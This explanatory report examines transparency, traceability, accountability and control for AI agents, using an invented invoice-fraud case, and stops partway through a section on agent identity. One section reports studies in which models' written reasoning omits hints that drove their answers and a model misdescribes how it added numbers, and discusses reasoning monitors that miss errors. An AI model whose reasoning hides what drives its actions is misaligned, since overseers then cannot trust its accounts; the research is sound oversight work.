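# Transparency, Traceability, Accountability and Control for Autonomous AI Agents

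## AI agents and the four governance questions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid invoice, while an agent can look the invoice up, compare it with the order, and pay it. Businesses use agents for coding, customer service and office work, and lawmakers, standards bodies and writers of ethical codes want them to be transparent, traceable, accountable and under control. These four terms often appear together, but each concerns a different question. The questions are easier to tell apart once it is clear what an agent consists of and which people and companies are involved with it.

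There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading AI companies. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording emphasises whom the work is for, and Anthropic's emphasises how the work is directed. The definition in the opening sentence is close to the one in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative models and sets aside the much older kind that follow fixed rules. A rule-based payment program can also lose money, but an engineer can, at least in principle, work out in advance what it will do with a given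 invoice.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding parts. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits ("check each invoice against the purchase order before paying"). Memory holds information from earlier steps, earlier conversations or outside sources. Planning is the model's trained ability to write out the steps for a task. Tools are functions that let the agent use other systems, such as a database search, an email account or a payment service.

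A tool call is only text, in which the model names a tool and the values to put into it. Ordinary software around the model reads this text, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. The agent therefore both observes and acts through tools. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a paper on agents for software engineering, argues that a tool's interface determines what the model can observe and how safely it can act on it.

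The cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the result an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have a type of action, an input and an output. The model chooses each step as it goes, so the same agent may take a different path through the same task next time. What an early step returns becomes part of what the model works from later. An email may therefore look harmless even though its figures came from a confidential file read three steps earlier. Memory can carry a fault beyond the task in which it arose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a poisoned attachment (a file altered to mislead it), acts on the contents and remembers them, so the fault is still present the next time the agent runs.

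One of an agent's tools can be another agent, called a sub-agent, which does part of its task. Agents may work in a line, each passing its output to the next, or one supervising agent may call specialists as it needs them. They may also run at the same time and hand work to one another, which IMDA calls a swarm. Using several agents is appealing partly for safety, since a developer can give each specialist a narrow set of permissions. But the work is harder to coordinate, because two agents may interpret the same request differently. When a sub-agent belongs to another company, the organisation that relies on its answer often cannot inspect how the sub-agent reached it.

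IMDA counts two more things as parts of an agent, and governance relies heavily on both. Controls limit what the agent may see or change, check its behaviour automatically, and require a person's approval at certain points. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. An agent confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) cannot affect anything outside it. An agent that can read a company's supplier records has a larger action-space, and permission to edit those records expands it further. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, can do almost anything its user could do on the same machine.

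Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal. It depends on how much of the procedure its instructions specify and how much people take part while it works.

An agent's autonomy can vary separately from the range of actions it can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has high autonomy but few possible actions, because it can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools has low autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as the developer's choice. A developer can keep a very capable model under supervision or let a less capable one run unsupervised, which may be quite safe if the job is simple enough.

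Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction (their "agency" is roughly action-space) but argue that designers cannot set one without considering the other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person gets to catch its mistakes, so it can be trusted with fewer actions. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run by itself because it cannot alter any official record, but an agent that files contracts needs more oversight. They offer this as a sketch for designers, without supporting measurements, and the steepness of the trade-off presumably depends on how good the model is.

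They also distinguish whether a person must approve an action, which is part of the autonomy design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a bank transfer easier to recall. They place payments among the actions that are hard to undo.

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, drawing on the roles that Feng and colleagues proposed for users. The last column of the table applies these levels to a single payment.

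| Level | What the person does | What happens to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A person approves it |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A person approves it |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | A person approves it if it exceeds a set amount |
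| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit it afterwards | The agent makes it alone |

For payments, the gap in oversight comes at "agent operates, human approves", because nobody reviews payments below the set amount. The same IMDA framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, so a threshold of this kind is a compromise. IMDA says it is needed because people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow once there are many of them.

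An agent's level in practice may also differ from the level in a policy document. A person who approves everything without reading it has in effect moved the agent to a more autonomous level, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. A product may also operate at more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms, people configured the agent closely beforehand, but once in service it could start when an email arrived or a database changed and carry out the whole task with no human involvement.

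### The parties

Several organisations are usually involved in one agent. The model developer trains the model. A platform provider supplies the environment where others build and run agents, and a system provider uses that environment to make a finished product, such as an agent that pays invoices. Tool providers run the outside services that the agent calls. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, and the user is whoever works with the agent or gives it tasks. "Provider" without a qualifier means whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, which for a finished agent will normally be the system provider. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

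The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from the study of human go-betweens, such as brokers and estate agents, who may know less than they need to or unintentionally act against the wishes of the people they represent. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that AI agents are also go-betweens of this kind, on a far larger scale. The principal is often also the user, but an employee may be the user who gives the agent its task while the employer is the principal. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent's immediate user may also be another agent.

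An affected outsider is someone who has no part in building or using the agent but bears some of the consequences. IMDA's diagram of the value chain ends with the end user, so it leaves out people such as a supplier whose bill goes unpaid or a job applicant whom an agent filters out. These outsiders often have no contract covering the agent and no access to its logs.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that when the work is divided among so many parties, no single entity bears clear responsibility. Their example is business platforms on which customers assemble their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. However, they worked mainly from public documents, and contracts between the companies may divide the duties more clearly than those documents show.

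### Four questions about one action

Suppose an agent has done something, and somebody wants to know more about it.

The transparency question is who can know what about the agent. An agent is transparent to an audience if relevant information about it is available to them and they can understand it. The traceability question is how a particular action came about and on whose authority. An action is traceable when records link it to what produced it and to whoever authorised it. The accountability question is who must answer for the action. Accountability requires an identified party that has to explain and justify its conduct to another party, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences. The control question is who could have limited or stopped the action. Control is the power to limit, direct, stop or reverse what an agent does.

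Official texts do not always separate accountability from traceability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, titled "Accountability and Traceability". The quoted wording covers only being able to trace an action to the entity on whose behalf it happens, not having to justify the action to somebody. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two more carefully. Accountability there depends on traceability, which means being able to reconstruct the circumstances of an action, including the people and systems involved, the data, the model version and the approvals.

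People who work with agents seem to draw similar distinctions without using these terms. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an agent had permission to act, but also about whether the action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A permission setting alone provides neither the control needed to undo an action nor the traceability needed to reconstruct it.

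Agents make transparency, traceability, accountability and control harder than systems that only produce text do, mainly because a person no longer stands between the output and its effect. When a chatbot writes harmful code, somebody still has to run it, but Staufer and colleagues note that an agent can attack a website directly. Even a full description of the model does not let an outsider predict which path an agent will take with a particular set of tools, so transparency about the model covers less of what matters. Tracing an action means following many steps, sometimes through several companies, and IMDA warns that identity systems designed around a single individual work poorly for agents that create sub-agents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) observes that responsibility shifts from distinct decisions to ongoing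 processes, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to anyone. Speed makes agents harder to control, since one invented stock figure can set off a run of wrong orders before anybody notices. Some of these problems predate agents, because chatbots already depended on models that their deployers could not inspect, although a chatbot's reader has a chance to reject a wrong answer.

### A constructed case: the invoice agent

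The following case is invented and describes no real company or incident.

A retailer uses an AI agent to check and pay its suppliers' invoices. The retailer is both principal and deployer. It bought the agent from a system provider, which built it on another company's platform with a third company's model. The agent can read incoming messages, invoices and supplier records, update the bank details in those records, and send payments from the retailer's account. It may pay up to 10,000 euros without approval. Above that amount, a finance employee must approve. IMDA calls this "agent operates, human approves".

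The retailer owes a regular supplier 9,400 euros. It receives a message in the supplier's name saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The invoice agent asks a sub-agent to verify the new details. An outside vendor runs this sub-agent as a paid service for checking bank details. The sub-agent replies that the account belongs to the supplier.

The reply is wrong, because the account belongs to the fraudster who sent the message. The invoice agent accepts the reply, changes the supplier's record and pays 9,400 euros into the fraudster's account. No employee sees the payment before it goes out, and the supplier is still unpaid.

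## Transparency: what is disclosed and to whom

Transparency requires a source to provide information that its audience can obtain and understand. Calling an agent "transparent" therefore means little without specifying what is disclosed and to whom. In the invoice case, the system provider may be able to read every instruction and tool call, while the retailer's finance staff may see only a list of completed payments. The supplier harmed by the agent can see that it has not been paid, but may not know that software handles its invoices.

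Different audiences also need different information. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, distinguishes developers, users and those responsible for governance. A developer looking for a bug wants to see every step, a user mostly wants to know what the agent can and cannot do, and an auditor wants evidence about data and compliance.

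### Four subjects of disclosure

The information can concern four different matters, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Subject of disclosure | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|
| That an agent is acting at all | The supplier learns that software reads its messages and pays its bills |
| How developers built and tested the agent | The retailer learns whether anyone tried to fool the agent with false bank details |
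| What the agent is doing now | A finance employee sees that the agent has just changed a supplier's account number |
| Why the agent took a particular action | An investigator learns that the agent relied on the sub-agent's reply |

A company can disclose one kind of information about an AI agent without disclosing others. For example, it might tell customers that they are chatting with an AI agent but not how the agent was tested, or publish a long test report but give employees no way to see what the agent is currently doing. The EU AI Act also treats some of these disclosures separately. Article 50 covers telling people that they are dealing with AI, and Article 13 covers what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers.

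### Explainability and interpretability

People often use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. An action is explainable if someone can give the reasons for it in terms a person understands. Interpretability is an understanding of which of the model's internal features respond to an input and how they lead to an output. Some researchers treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does.

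Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Researchers traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some internal features did the addition, while others worked like a lookup table, giving the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The tracing was interpretability research, whereas the model's own account was an explanation that anyone could follow but that left out the lookup table.

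Transparency also depends on whether information reaches anyone. A developer may have a good explanation for a payment but keep it confidential. Publishing all of a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) may still not show readers why it paid a particular invoice. A company can also be transparent about what it doesn't know, by telling customers that nobody can fully explain the model's choices, which is useful information when they are deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

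### What agent developers publish

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues is the most detailed count of what developers disclose. For the latest edition, from 2025, seven of the researchers used public sources to fill in 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents, and at least one other annotator checked every entry. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 fields were empty. Business platforms had the highest share of these fields empty, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

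Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell users or outsiders by default that they are dealing with AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. Agents often don't identify themselves to websites either. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a site verify where they came from.

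Information about testing was scarcer. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent itself as well as its underlying model. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23, although they reported capability scores for nine. Even for the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agents' behaviour in only four cases, according to the AI Agent Index website.

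Users could see more of what an agent was doing while it worked. Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions along with their written reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

These figures are almost a year old. They also cover only what developers publish, so they miss any tests that a developer keeps private or shows only to paying customers. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The Index leaves out specialised products, so it would not cover an agent that only pays invoices.

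### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A test report helps a customer only if it describes the system the customer is using. After release, providers can change the model or the standing instructions, safety filters or software around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure. The study covered nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run other developers' models for customers. One rater scored the companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to the services, and a co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores.

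| Practice | Model providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Names the exact fixed version that it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the model in service is the one it tested | 0 |

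Only Anthropic names the tested version, and Abraham and Bucknall count it as a partial case because some of its reported figures come from several internal versions. The more common problem is that outsiders cannot tell which version the published scores apply to. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores but refers to the models by general names, while customers call dated versions. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

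Abraham and Bucknall could observe only what the companies make public, and they found that outsiders cannot check whether a provider has secretly swapped a tested model for an untested one. This does not prove that any provider has done so. Better practice seems feasible, since one host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, which lets customers confirm that nothing has changed. *From Traceability to Justifiability* found a similar gap in the default records of 47 software delivery platforms.

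The retailer in the invoice case is two steps removed from the model. Even if it read the model's safety results before buying the agent, the model developer may have updated the model since then, and the system provider may have rewritten the agent's instructions. The retailer's copy of the results would not reflect either change.

### The catch-22

One possible reason for thin disclosure is that customers do not ask for it early enough. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical roles, and the others worked in areas such as product management and design.

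The "catch-22" comes from one of these participants, who considered transparency essential for businesses to trust agents and build them into their operations. However, people deciding whether to adopt an agent first want proof that it works, and require transparency only after the agent has proved useful and they have started to depend on it. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens.

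By that point some information may no longer exist. A developer can write a clearer manual after an incident, but cannot recover details that the system never stored. If the retailer waits until it has lost 9,400 euros to ask how the vendor's sub-agent checked the account, the vendor may have kept only the answer. Naik and colleagues therefore suggest building in a minimum of transparency from the start, along with ways to investigate failures later.

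One person's remark is weak evidence of a general pattern, and early adopters who build their own tools probably tolerate more opacity than a bank's compliance department would. Still, the remark is consistent with the Index, where more than twice as many agents had published capability scores as had their own system cards.

### Whether written reasoning makes an agent transparent

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems to explain in ordinary language why an agent did something, which is what an investigator wants to know, and many researchers treat it as such an explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. They estimated that in 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account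 of the model's reasoning.

A chain of thought is faithful if it identifies the factors that produced the answer and correctly describes how they did so. To test this, experimenters usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably made the difference, and the experimenters check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In earlier tests that Barez and colleagues cite, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39% of the time.

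Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of hint-driven answers for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. In a keyword search, the reasoning text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only about 28.6%. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out a lot. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

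The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted clues are also unlike most of an agent's work. But reasoning can be unfaithful without any planted clue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" when asked whether X was greater than Y and also whether Y was greater than X, and its own experiments found reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

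*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which a model's reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed that reasoning to do the task. An agent probably needs to write down its working to reconcile a forty-line invoice, but it may not need to write anything down to decide whether an email looks genuine.

Faithful reasoning can also be uninformative. The invoice agent might write that it would update the supplier's record because the checking service had confirmed the account. That would accurately explain why it paid, but the reader would still not learn that the service was wrong.

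Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be useful without being a complete explanation. A person or another program can monitor it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around a spending limit. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Barez and colleagues also want to keep written reasoning for this purpose. However, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's statement, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that this advantage may be fragile under different training methods or as models grow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has committed to publishing such results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains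 an important part of its safety strategy.

A monitor also has to understand what it reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model under study, it chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models under study, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A stronger jury might do better, but this one made these errors even with the reference answer.

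Li and colleagues also point out that the text a user sees may differ from the original reasoning. A provider's summary may omit hesitations and reversals that a monitor needs to judge how confident to be. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems to investigate than for proving why an agent acted, and the absence of suspicious passages is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

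### Seeing without understanding

The best-known criticism of transparency is *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), by the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. It questions the assumption that people who can see inside a system will know enough to govern it. The paper predates today's agents, but several of the ten limitations of transparency it lists apply readily to them.

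People may not understand what is disclosed to them. An employee who opens the full trace of a payment may find hundreds of lines of tool calls and have no idea which one matters. An organisation can also, by accident or on purpose, release so much that nobody can find the relevant part. A participant in the study by Naik and colleagues complained of agents that "talk a lot" and produce more information than anyone can follow. Some disclosures do harm. If the retailer published its 10,000-euro approval threshold, it would help fraudsters choose the size of their invoices. Systems also change, so what is disclosed about one version may not hold for the next, a problem that Abraham and Bucknall later measured.

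Ananny and Crawford's objection goes beyond the quality of the information. They argue that transparency can be disconnected from power, because people may see a wrong clearly but have no way to make anyone respond. They recommend looking across a system, at the people, organisations and technology that together make it work, rather than only inside it. This approach suits the invoice case because perfect knowledge of the model's inner workings would explain little about the loss, which also depended on an outside vendor's mistake and on the retailer's decision to let one agent both change bank details and send money.

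Defenders of transparency can accept much of this and still argue that disclosure can work if it is designed for a specific audience. Naik and colleagues suggest that designers ask who the system should be transparent to, and which information those people could act on. The developer might get the full trace, while the finance employee gets a short alert that the agent is about to make a first payment to a new account. In the invoice case, the most useful disclosure might be a two-line notice to the supplier about the change to its bank details, sent before the payment to the contact address already on file. The real supplier would have recognised the fraud at once, without knowing anything about language models.

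The drawback of tailoring is that somebody must decide what each audience will not see. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that a summary simple enough for users may omit what an auditor needs, so the fuller information has to remain available to someone. A well-designed message also does not settle the objection about power, which Jonathan Fox has raised about transparency in public institutions too. If nobody at the retailer reads the supplier's reply, the agent will still send the money even though the supplier knows about the fraud.

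## Traceability: linking actions to causes and authorisers

When the supplier asks where its money is, the retailer has to work out how 9,400 euros reached a stranger's account. If the payment is traceable, an investigator can work backwards through the records, from the bank transfer to the changed supplier record, then to the sub-agent's reply and finally to the fraudster's message. The records should also lead to the person who allowed the agent to pay bills of this size by itself.

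### Definitions in standards and research

ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for making and maintaining software, defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a link between two or more things, especially when one comes before the other. Rashid Azarang, an independent researcher, quotes this definition in *From Traceability to Justifiability*. The things might be a requirement and the software that meets it, or a task and the check that follows it. Traceability can therefore be partial. For example, the retailer may be able to link the payment to its agent but not to the instructions the agent had that day.

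The narrower "Accountability and Traceability" principle, SA-8(22), comes from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. To trace an action to the entity on whose behalf it is taken, an organisation's systems must uniquely identify that entity, record the relevant sequence of actions, and protect the record from unauthorised reading and changes.

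Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks for more. Records should establish how a system worked, but also how people created it and for what purpose. The retailer would then need to be able to find out who decided that one agent could both change bank details and send money, and why. Kroll drew these requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and treats traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. (Philosophers use "tracing" differently, for a condition of meaningful human control that concerns what people understand rather than what they record.)

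For an agent, the NIST requirement is probably not enough by itself. The invoice agent makes every payment on the retailer's behalf, so naming the retailer doesn't distinguish good payments from bad ones. An investigator also needs links from each payment to its causes.

### Logs, provenance and justification

A log can record many events without making any of them traceable. If the entries for a payment and a sub-agent's reply share no identifier, nobody can tell which reply led to which payment. Azarang describes a software team's automated release process that approved a new version based on fourteen test records, all of which had an empty field where the tested version should have been identified. The one remaining identifier referred to a slot on the server and was the same for two different releases, so it could not show which of them had been tested.

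Provenance is the record of where a thing came from and what happened to it. The provenance of the new bank details would show that they arrived in an email and that the agent copied them into the supplier's record. Traceability also requires links between the provenance record and other things, such as the payment and the rule that allowed it.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, apply the idea to data that flows through many connected systems, which may be under different management. They point out that these records can guide decisions in advance and help investigators afterwards. For instance, the retailer's software could hold any payment to an account number that came from an email in the past week. Provenance exposes dependencies that people would otherwise miss, though they don't expect it to solve every accountability problem.

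Justification is a further step because a fully traceable payment can still be a bad idea. Azarang asks whether the evidence available at the time warranted the action, and notes that this is the only such check that can return "no". If the retailer's policy required a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details and nobody had called, a justification check would block the change. A trace would show the missing call only if somebody looked for it later.

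Azarang sets out what this requires when a team releases a new version of an AI system. The released program must be the one the team evaluated, with the same model, instructions and tools. The test results must come from that configuration, not an earlier one. Someone entitled to approve the release must have approved this version, in the right order relative to the tests. Software can check all of this from good records, but not whether the person who approved the release thought about it.

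### What the records must contain

To reconstruct an agent's action, an investigator has to know what was running, what happened during the task, and who had allowed it.

| Record | Content in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the model in service at the time |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions that day, including any rule about changed bank details |
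| Tool definitions | What the tools for editing records and sending payments could do, and what inputs they took |
| Retrieved data | The fraudster's message, and the supplier's record before the change |
| Tool calls | The question to the sub-agent, its reply, the edit and the transfer |
| Approvals | Who put the agent into service and who set the 10,000-euro threshold |
| Identity | Which agent acted and for whom, and which sub-agent replied |
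| Time | When each step happened, and in what order |

For ordinary software, a record of the program's code is often enough, but for an agent it usually isn't, because someone can change the model or the instructions while the code stays the same. Azarang allows an exception for systems with a fixed model, instructions stored alongside the code, unchanging tools and no retrieval of outside information, which excludes an agent that reads incoming email.

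The log needs to include the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves, because an investigator can't count on recreating the event. The checking service may give a different answer later, and the agent may act differently when rerun.

Logs can easily omit approvals, because people often give them in meetings and emails. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording approvals in the same log as technical events. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that others can use to check what happened. Theirs would include approvals, waivers (permission to skip a normal safeguard) and attestations (formal statements, for example that testing is complete), each with a named owner and a reason. *Statement 4*, Australian government guidance on auditing AI, similarly calls for a record of who changed a system,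 on what authority and why. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

In the invoice case, no employee approved the payment. A log that ends with "no approval required" is accurate, but it doesn't record who decided that payments under 10,000 euros need no approval. An investigator looking for an authoriser has to go back to that decision, which may be months old.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that their proposal is practical. Add-ons to a company's existing tools send events to a shared log, and managers can add approvals without coding. An auditor can retrieve all the records for one model or deployment. The program covers the training and operation of language models better than it covers an agent's individual tool calls, and the researchers acknowledge that systems with many components will need a common event format. They did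 not test whether investigators reach better conclusions with such a log and leave that to future work.

### Names and digests

A log can identify an agent's configuration by a name or by a digest. A name such as "invoice agent, version 12" is a label that people maintain, and it can stay the same while what it refers to changes, as happened with "deepseek-chat". A digest is a short string computed from the content by a mathematical procedure called a hash function. Changing one word of the agent's instructions gives a completely different digest, and with a good hash function, finding two texts with the same digest is practically impossible.

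If the retailer had stored a digest of the agent's instructions with each payment, it could check whether the file the system provider hands over after the fraud is the one the agent was using. Somebody still has to keep the file, since nobody can rebuild the instructions from the digest.

Azarang surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms to see what they record by default. Twenty build and release ordinary software, and 27 serve models or run agents. Four questions for each platform gave 188 cells, each graded twice, with the second pass blind to the first.

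| Recorded by default | Build-and-release platforms, out of 20 | Model-serving and agent platforms, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| A digest of the program or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of builds, models or agent configurations | 0 | 11 |
| A digest of the full behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

The full behavioural configuration includes the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings. Of the 27 model-serving and agent platforms, 16 gave this configuration fixed version numbers or names. None recorded a digest of it by default, and only two offered even a partial digest as an option.

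Version numbers are much better than nothing, but an agent can change while its version number stays the same. On Google's Vertex AI, a fixed revision records where some of the agent's files are stored but not their contents. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can switch the model that answers requests without creating a new deployment. Several platforms also fail to record who approved a deployment, although they record who requested it.

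The survey has obvious weaknesses. Documentation may not match what a platform does, language models did the grading, and one person settled the disagreements. For the model-serving and agent platforms, the two passes agreed on only 78 of 108 cells. The zero in the bottom row is more reliable than the other figures because the blind pass also found no platform that met the standard. That number may rise, since several groups are working on standard ways to describe these configurations. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027. In the meantime, a company can compute its own digests, but it has to decide to do so before something goes wrong.

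Outsiders may also be unable to check existing records. Azarang looked at 15 public software projects that use tools to sign a statement of how they built each release. Five had statements that anyone could verify from start to finish, and two had releases with no such statement. Azarang could not assess the other eight, mostly because their release pages carried only source code and the finished programs were elsewhere.

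### A log that reveals tampering

The retailer, the system provider and the checking service may each prefer a different version of events, so an investigator needs to know whether anyone has edited the log. A hash chain helps by linking each entry to the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the text of entry i, `H` is a hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of text end to end. The result, `h_i`, is the digest stored beside the entry. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, `h_0`. Ojewale and colleagues use this construction in their program.

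Suppose the invoice agent's log has five entries:

- e1: a message arrives with new bank details for the supplier
- e2: the agent asks the sub-agent to check the account
- e3: the sub-agent replies that the account belongs to the supplier
- e4: the agent changes the supplier's record
- e5: the agent sends 9,400 euros

Suppose someone changes e3 to "account not confirmed", which would shift the blame from the checking service to the invoice agent. An auditor who joins h2 to the new e3 and computes the digest will find that it doesn't match the stored h3. If the culprit also replaces h3, the mismatch moves to the fourth entry, because the stored h4 was computed from the old h3. To hide the edit, the culprit has to recompute h3, h4 and h5.

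Unfortunately, a computer can do that in a fraction of a second. The hash function is public, so anyone able to rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain with no mismatches. The retailer can guard against this by regularly sending the latest digest to somebody outside the company, such as its auditor. The table assumes the auditor received h5 before the tampering.

| What someone does | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does it show with an outside copy of h5? |
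|---|---|---|
| Edits e3 and leaves the digests alone | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes e3, or swaps e3 and e4 | Yes | Yes |
| Edits e3 and recomputes h3, h4 and h5 | No | Yes |
| Deletes e5 and h5 from the end | No | Yes |
| Writes a false e3 in the first place | No | No |
| Never records the reply at all | No | No |

Replaying a simple chain cannot confirm that nobody has cut the log short, because if someone removes the last of five entries, the first four still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain does confirm this is therefore too strong for a simple chain. The auditor needs the outside copy, or at least the expected number of entries. Entries added since the last outside copy remain unprotected.

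The last two rows are a more basic problem, because a hash chain protects a log entry whether or not it is true. In the invoice case, e3 accurately records an inaccurate reply, and the chain will preserve it. If the agent wrote its own log and wrongly entered "approved by finance", the chain would preserve that too. It is therefore safer for separate software to record tool calls as they pass through it, and for someone to compare the log with independent records such as the bank's statement.

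Even a complete and accurate log shows only the order of events, not, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, whether one caused another. The reply came before the payment, but the agent might have paid anyway. If the retailer has kept the full configuration, it could run the agent many times in an isolated copy of its systems with a different reply and see how often the agent still pays.

### Identity and delegation

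If the invoice agent logged in with an employee's password, each payment would appear in the log as the employee's own. IMDA recommends several practices to prevent this kind of confusion. At the retailer they might work as follows:

1. The retailer gives the agent its own identity, with a cryptographic key so that it can prove which agent it is.
2. The retailer enters that identity in a central register, with the finance department as its owner. IMDA also allows a supervising agent to fill this role, in which case an investigator has to keep going until the trail reaches a person or department.
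3. When a task starts, the retailer's systems issue a token, which is a signed digital permission that the agent presents with each request. The token names the agent, the department it acts for, what it may do and when the permission expires.
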